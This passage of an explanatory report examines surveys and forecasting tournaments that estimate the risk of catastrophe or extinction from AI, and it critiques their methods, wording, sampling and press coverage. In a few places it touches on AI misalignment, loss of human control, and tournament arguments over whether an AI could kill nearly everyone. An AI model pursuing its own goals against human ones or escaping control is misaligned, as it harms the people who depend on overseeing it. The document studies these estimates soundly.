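This experiment did not include AI researchers, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect among them. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers have quantitative training and know the subject. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace adds that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also points to the many answers of 10% and above, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts to express a tiny risk.

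The argument about whole numbers is not convincing, because the college graduates also had a median of 5%, not 0% or 1%, and it still fell sharply when the format changed. Evidently, people can answer 5% and then accept a tiny number a little later.

Grace makes a stronger argument based on researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI. They have had more chance to compare the risk with other improbable events, but their probability estimates are similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. If such reflection reliably cut estimates to almost nothing, theirs should be lower. The comparison is imperfect, though, because worry about the risk may have led them to think about it.

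The answer format also affects researchers' forecasts. In 2023, researchers given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022. This factor of two is tiny compared with the factor of 750,000, but it comes from the same population as the risk figures.

It is unclear whether percentages or "1 in X" odds are more reliable for eliciting estimates of very small risks. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which gives advice on presenting risks to readers, notes that percentages below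 1% are awkward because they need decimals. But it also warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. Survey respondents filling in the X in "1 in X" could make the same mistake.

The experiment doesn't justify dividing the researchers' 5% by 750,000, or by any other particular number. But although the 5% held up when the question was reworded, it hasn't been tested with a different answer format. That test would be easy to run. A survey could give a random half of the researchers the percentage version and the other half "1 in X", with and without examples. Even a modest effect would matter, since a drop in the median from 5% to 1 in 100 would cut the headline figure to a fifth.

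Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities much smaller than 1%. This makes no difference to the median and hardly any to the mean, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who pooled the answers by their odds.

### The sponsor

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as one of several AI Impacts funders that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Some researchers suspect that the movement's views influenced the survey questions.

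Grace replied in the article that AI Impacts' staff disagree about the risk more than outsiders suppose, and that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. In the FAQ, she says that the team has little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias in the sample to please funders who wanted a biased one.

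A sponsor could also influence who answers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also don't prove that each logo attracted people with the same opinions.

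The 2016 wave is more reassuring because it had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

The team registered its plans for the 2023 survey in advance and published the anonymised answers, so anyone who suspects dishonest analysis can check the risk figures. Adamczewski later used the published answers to rework the forecasts of dates.

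Grace's reply addresses incentives but not the simpler possibility that sincere belief shapes the questions. Even without pressure from a funder, people who believe that AI may end humanity will tend to think of questions about extinction and to word them in ways that seem natural to others who share that belief. Registering a plan in advance does not help, because the questions are already part of the plan. Sceptics would have blind spots of their own, so the best remedy would be for critics and organisers to write the next extinction questions together.

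## Surveys of researchers' worries, priorities and policy views

Asking researchers about extinction may itself raise their estimates of its likelihood. A survey can avoid this by not mentioning extinction and asking researchers to describe their worries in their own words. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) did this with several thousand AI researchers, and about 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

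O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, present this result as a correction to a public debate that focuses too much on extinction. The result suggests that extinction is a prominent worry for few researchers, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely, because the question was about worry rather than likelihood.

### The greatest worry

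The UCL team collected 43,325 AI papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 to a large online preprint archive, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. It found 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey. The team analysed the responses of the 4,260 who finished it and gave their consent.

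O'Donovan's UCL team thinks its survey is the largest yet of AI researchers, but few of the people it invited took part. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the team analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited. The 2023 ESPAI, which paid its respondents, had a response rate of 15%. The UCL team offered no payment, and it assumes that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to reply.

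It also reached a wider group than ESPAI, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter were in the United States, 29% in the European Union and only 8% in China. The questionnaire was in English.

The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand under 51 labels and gave some answers two or three labels. The table shows the eight most common labels, followed by the five closest to existential catastrophe.

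| Label | Share of answers | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
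| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

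The most common theme was how people use AI outside the laboratory. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk came sixteenth on the full list. More people worried about others exaggerating what AI can do than about AI possibly destroying humanity.

Existential risk ranked low partly because the team divided the answers into so many labels. The average label applied to only about 2.7% of answers, and existential risk was slightly more common than that. The team also put closely related fears under separate labels. For example, it put one respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable under "disempowerment", although permanent disempowerment is a form of existential catastrophe.

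The last five rows add up to 12%. The share of answers with at least one of those labels is between 4% and 12%, and probably closer to 12%, since most answers got only one label. But not all of the people who gave these answers feared a catastrophe. The team's example for "alignment and control" is about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which a bank or a hospital could be doing today.

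The largest categories are vague too. Karanam, who read thousands of the answers as the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. Some may have meant students cheating, and others engineered viruses. Karanam also acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the labels, and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

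### Why 3% and 5% do not contradict each other

About 3% of the researchers who answered the UCL survey named existential risk, while the 5% from ESPAI is the median respondent's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% and the chance of serious election disinformation at 90%. When asked for their greatest worry, 97 name disinformation and three name existential catastrophe, even though they all agree on the odds. If all hundred then cut their estimates of catastrophe to 0.1% but kept their greatest worries, the median estimate would fall from 5% to 0.1%, while the share naming catastrophe would stay at 3%.

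Scientific American reported that half of ESPAI respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The half is comparable to UCL's 3% because both are shares of people, while the 5% is a probability. The two shares differ so much because someone can give a danger a 5% chance without ranking it above every other worry. When asked about concern, ESPAI respondents also put everyday harms such as false information first.

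Still, the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would put that risk far above fake news, but hardly any of the UCL respondents seem to have done so.

Disbelief in very capable machines explains only part of this. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, but the figures were only 5% and 1%. Perhaps people worry most about harms they can already see, however they rate the distant ones. Or perhaps many researchers who put the risk at 5% on a questionnaire do not hold that belief firmly, which would fit the large effect of answer formats on the general public. Asking the same people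 both questions, with the open one first, would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Each area would have got 12.5% if the experts had spread their choices evenly. No single worry dominated here either. The leading percentages are much higher than UCL's, but choosing from a list produces larger shares than answering in a blank box.

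The survey results do not fully support O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. A researcher can worry most about misuse and still expect superintelligence. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, though the team did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive.

### How researchers compare with the public

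The UCL team expected researchers and the public to hold very different opinions, and on the benefits of AI they do. The figures below for the public come from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics.

| View of AI | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

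The two groups' views on harms were much closer. From a list of possible negative effects, both chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

This agreement comes only from the list, because the team had no answers from the public to the open question. So the survey cannot show whether ordinary people would name extinction more or less often than researchers do. The researchers also came from 92 countries and the public from one, although the team found no large differences between its UK respondents and the rest.

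An earlier study used a different method and found more mixed feelings among scientists. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and others grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. This resembles the ESPAI finding that most researchers give some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and it suggests that the 87% in the UCL survey includes many people who take the risks seriously.

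In a poll of American adults published in October 2026, 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten thought the US government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. That figure is not comparable with the 4% of UCL researchers who named alignment and control, because agreeing that something should be a priority is much easier than naming it unprompted as one's greatest worry.

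### Scaling, speed and responsibility

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means using more computing power and data with much the same methods.

The question asked only about current approaches, so the result does not show that researchers do not expect AGI, although people often cite it as evidence of this. A respondent who expected one new idea to produce AGI within five years could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The 76% is therefore compatible with the 51% in the UCL survey who thought AGI was inevitable by some route, at some time. The result also does not directly measure views on danger. The answers date from 2025 at the latest, and "current approaches"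 have changed since then.

When respondents to the AAAI survey were asked to choose between two priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. The wording probably increased the majority, because few people would say they prefer an unacceptable balance.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to favour speed, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment. Disagreeing does not imply wanting a halt, since a researcher who thought the current pace about right could also have disagreed.

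Researchers agreed more about who should be responsible for AI's real-world impacts. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents said it should be the people who create the systems. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) wanted companies to get explicit permission from the people who made the text or images. Most respondents thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities.

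### Two earlier surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the policy answers from the 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. It lists 3,030 people contacted, not the 2,652 given earlier, which makes the response rate 17%.

In the same survey, 68% said AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority. So researchers can want more safety work without thinking a catastrophe is likely. In ESPAI, the share rose from 49% in 2016 to nearly 70% in 2022, and the 2019 result suggests most of that rise may have come in the first three years. But the two teams worded some questions differently, so the timing is uncertain.

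Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nearly every problem scored around 2.5, which shows that ratings are a weak measure of priorities, because respondents can call everything important. However, researchers rated value alignment (AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values) as less important than the American public had.

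Respondents held firmer views on what researchers themselves should do. 59% supported reviewing work for possible harm before publication if it had some chance of adverse impact. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed military work on logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up weapons work of this kind.

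In 2022 another team surveyed researchers who work on language technology, and 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* reported this in its headline as 36% who "fear" such a catastrophe. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 40% could both have agreed. A catastrophe on that scale also need not be existential.

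The same article reports that nearly three-quarters of the researchers thought AI could soon bring revolutionary change to society, but only 41% thought AI should be regulated. Researchers' views on regulation may have shifted since. O'Donovan and colleagues say a later Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that, like the public, they wanted more regulation.

### The reported majority for slowing down

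*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. If the sample was representative of the field, this would be a much stronger result than UCL's four in ten.

Searches turned up only this press report, not the survey itself, so its organiser, sample and exact wording are unconfirmed. "Slowing or stopping" covers both a modest delay and a ban, and many researchers might support an international slowdown but oppose one that applied only to their own country. A sample of safety researchers would also give a very different answer from a sample of conference authors. Until those details are available, the figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Open letters such as *Pacing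 the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed, are also weak evidence, because a count of signatures does not show what share of researchers agree.

### National security practitioners

People who have worked in defence, diplomacy and intelligence know how governments handle dangerous technologies, which machine-learning researchers seldom do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 of them in the United States for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

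The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page reports that 47% of respondents had worked for the Defense Department and 36% for the State Department, and that nearly a quarter had served in government for 20 years or more. The 70-question survey began on 30 April 2026. Because 93% of respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, they do not represent security officials in general.

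The institute ran the survey with support from, and in partnership with, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Under the survey institute's published policy, supporters do not determine its conclusions. The partnership may still have influenced which questions it thought worth asking, as may also be true of ESPAI's funders.

Respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) estimated the risk that AI causes a catastrophe and gave the highest risk they would accept for the sake of continuing to pursue global AI leadership. The main result is that a majority put the risk at or above that limit. The comparison is modelled on the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge whether the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was low enough to go ahead.

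People in that majority do not necessarily consider a catastrophe likely. The majority includes someone who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept only 0.5%, but not someone who estimates it at 20% and would accept 30%. It also includes people whose two numbers are equal, although they have not said that the risk is too high. The result reflects respondents' judgement about whether the risk is worth taking as well as its probability, and the ESPAI questions on catastrophe do not measure that judgement.

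In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, say every finding assumes that AI could become extraordinarily powerful. On that assumption, respondents leaned towards caution over speed and would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. They also agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it before it mattered.

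## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

The surveys described so far mostly took one answer from each person, and nobody had to defend it. In structured elicitation, participants write down their reasons, read other people's, and can then revise their estimates. Some organisers also pay them for accuracy, or for arguments that help others.

Participants who compare forecasts and explain their reasoning can correct errors that a one-off survey leaves in. Someone who misread a definition may notice when everyone else's answers are a hundred times lower, and someone who wrote 50% because they had no better idea has to explain that answer. However, far fewer researchers will commit several months to a project than 16 minutes to a survey, so the groups are small and their members are unusual.

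### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her results table includes 88 superforecasters, so she has probably swapped the two numbers.

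According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, the experts were supposed to provide knowledge and the superforecasters were supposed to provide skill at prediction. With prize money at stake, the two groups were then supposed to converge on good forecasts.

Participants gave a numerical forecast and a written rationale for each question. Over four stages they discussed the questions in teams and revised both, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

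The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that looked beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The institute also offered prizes for good rationales, to encourage participants to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

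Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's opinions, a skill that may or may not correlate with predicting the future. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they also make better forecasts decades ahead.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

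| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters', but it comes from only 29 people, far fewer than answered the ESPAI questions. Neither outcome covers permanent disempowerment without mass death. The direct ESPAI questions do include it, so the 3% and ESPAI's 5% are estimates of different things.

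These medians are often confused with another pair from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Secondary accounts that present these figures as AI risk double the experts' estimate of that risk and multiply the superforecasters' by more than two and a half. The corresponding medians for a catastrophe from any cause were 20% and 9%.

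In its introduction, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes an estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI to the tournament's "forecasters", but that estimate came only from the 29 AI experts. The superforecasters, who were about half of all participants, put the chance at 0.38%.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. In the team write-ups, sceptics defended the low estimates by arguing that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

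Despite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was more underfunded.

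### What if advanced AI arrives by 2070?

Respondents to the survey after the tournament also estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar extent. The first row below includes only these respondents' tournament forecasts, so it differs slightly from the previous table.

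| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row but only a little over twice theirs in the last. Much of the disagreement seems to be about when AGI will arrive and how soon afterwards it could cause the worst harm.

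The wording of the follow-up question makes this less certain. As Hadshar quotes it, the question was about "human extinction", without specifying that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, so someone who answered 1% may have thought that AGI added little or no danger. The expert column is also based on only 21 to 23 people.

### Why so few people changed their minds

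The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed despite the arguments and the prize money, even among the most active participants. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion.

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. A person who learns that well-informed people give a probability eight times higher or lower should normally move their own estimate at least part of the way toward it. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but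 not for the short run, and overestimated the others' long-run worry.

I think the point about extreme forecasts is weak, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Misjudging the other participants is better evidence of bias, but forecasters who do so could still be right about AI.

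In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback on it often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. The same participant described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. If they are right, the tournament mainly shows that slow written exchanges between strangers do not persuade people, and the same arguments might be more persuasive in conversation.

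Dropouts further limited the debate. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed had fewer experts to argue with. One participant thought the dropouts mattered, but also suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

Recruitment is another possible cause. According to a passage from the full report quoted by a commenter, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many in that movement had been discussing AI risk for years, and an institute employee says that most of the experts arrived with considered views. People who have already heard the main objections have less reason to change their views when they hear them again.

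A commenter suggests that personality also explains the gap. Forecasting tournaments are a normal hobby for superforecasters but a strange use of time for academics, so the academics who took part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This fits the commenter's suggestion fairly well, because knowing a lot about machine learning is no reason to be more afraid of nuclear war. But a shared belief that civilisation is fragile would produce the same pattern, and nobody measured the participants' personalities.

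These explanations can all be partly true. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why they disagreed.

Track records have not settled whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-range accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

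Reciprocal scores give the sceptics only limited support, even though in both groups the people who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% instead of 3%, but that fifth is only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well.

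### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament produced one set of forecasts. In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that it questions every month and plans to keep questioning into 2028. When a standing panel's average changes, its members have probably changed their minds, whereas a change between two waves of ESPAI could also come from a different set of people answering.

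The institute chose LEAP's experts partly for their standing in their fields. When it published the first results, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Of the industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to represent the US population. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

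Those waves covered the general pace of AI progress, AI in science, and its adoption and social effects. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The public gave the first a 43% chance. A panellist could expect effects this large without expecting a disaster.

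Experts from different fields gave similar forecasts. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they tended to expect somewhat slower progress.

LEAP's agreement on AI progress is not evidence of agreement on risk. Despite the eightfold gap in the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-range indicators. People can expect much the same from AI over the next few years and still disagree enormously about whether it will eventually kill everyone.

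The published results of the first three waves do not include a probability of an AI catastrophe. An institute employee said in late 2025 that the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, for which it can recruit people who know the particular danger well, and that later waves would include some questions about risk.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The best-known dispute about LEAP concerns a question in its first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

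In November 2025 a critic pointed out that the question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore not probabilities of the scenarios, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

A panellist might be certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. She would answer 30%, although she has no doubt about what AI will do. A second panellist might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect progress so slow that nobody would. He would also answer 30%, because that is the average share he expects. His answer equals his probability of rapid progress because he expects the panel to be unanimous either way. Readers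 cannot tell from the published 23% how many experts were answering like him.

The critic also complained that the institute had left out the words "best matching". Even the slow scenario described considerable progress, and a panellist who expected less still had to spread the votes among the three options. Reporting the result as the chance of the slow scenario suggests that panellists expected everything in its description to happen.

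One of the report's authors accepted the complaint about "best matching" straight away but defended treating the answers as probabilities. Asking people to predict a later vote gives the institute something definite to score and reward, much as reciprocal scoring did in the tournament. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to treat a vote share as a probability.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its public summary. In the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to judge the rapid scenario the closest match. The correction doesn't affect LEAP's many questions about measurable things, such as electricity use or drug sales.

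### The study behind the "20% chance" of catastrophe

In July 2026, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI doing something "catastrophic" within five years, a far more alarming estimate than any from the tournament. The original study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, contains no such overall estimate.

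The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

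The researchers invited 826 people, whom they found through their own database and participants' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. About 45% of those who named their employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked for leading AI companies.

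Each expert rated only those of the 24 risk areas they knew about. For each area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and again assuming that governments and organisations take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four areas with the highest figures in the study's list of most severe risks, and for misalignment, the area closest to the usual fear of losing control of AI.

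| Area of risk | Experts in the area | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The reported 20% evidently comes from the first two rows. The newspaper's full headline also wrongly presented an average probability as a share of people, as happened with the Oxford survey. It stated that one in five scientists "think" AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

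A University of Queensland press statement (2026) is also imprecise. It says the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, while the study reports at least 10% for each of 18 areas. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The press's 20% is therefore close to the lowest total the averages allow, not a middle estimate. The researchers did not ask for a total and warn against inferring a high one, since catastrophes in different areas are likely to be correlated.

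However, the bar for "catastrophic" was low. This one category covered everything from $100 billion in financial losses to the end of humanity, including more than a million deaths and a "total surveillance state". The researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They suspect that some experts thought mainly of financial losses because they are easy to count. An expert could therefore answer 20% because of the possible cost of cybercrime over five years, without expecting mass deaths.

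The tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths. For 2030, the median forecast was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts, compared with averages of around 20% in the Delphi study's top two areas. The gap is so wide partly because the projects counted different events, and partly because the tournament reported medians and the Delphi study reported averages.

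Here too, the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic harm after three rounds of feedback. The later rounds showed them their earlier answers already filled in, which made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. The experts did largely agree that users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI are the most responsible for reducing the risks.

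MIT Sloan, the university's business school, says in its summary that these risks are far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. The study bases this claim on dam safety guidelines. Engineers can estimate a dam's failure rate from its design and the record of similar dams. The researchers describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, so the comparison makes them look more reliable than they are.

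## How well experts have predicted AI progress

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that will fit both forecasts almost equally well. People therefore look at how well the same groups predicted AI progress, which they can check within a few years.

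In early checks, AI progressed faster than forecast. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two standard tests, or benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Grey and Segerie report that scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected, and that a follow-up contest for 2023 had the same result. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

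### Milestones from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
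| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

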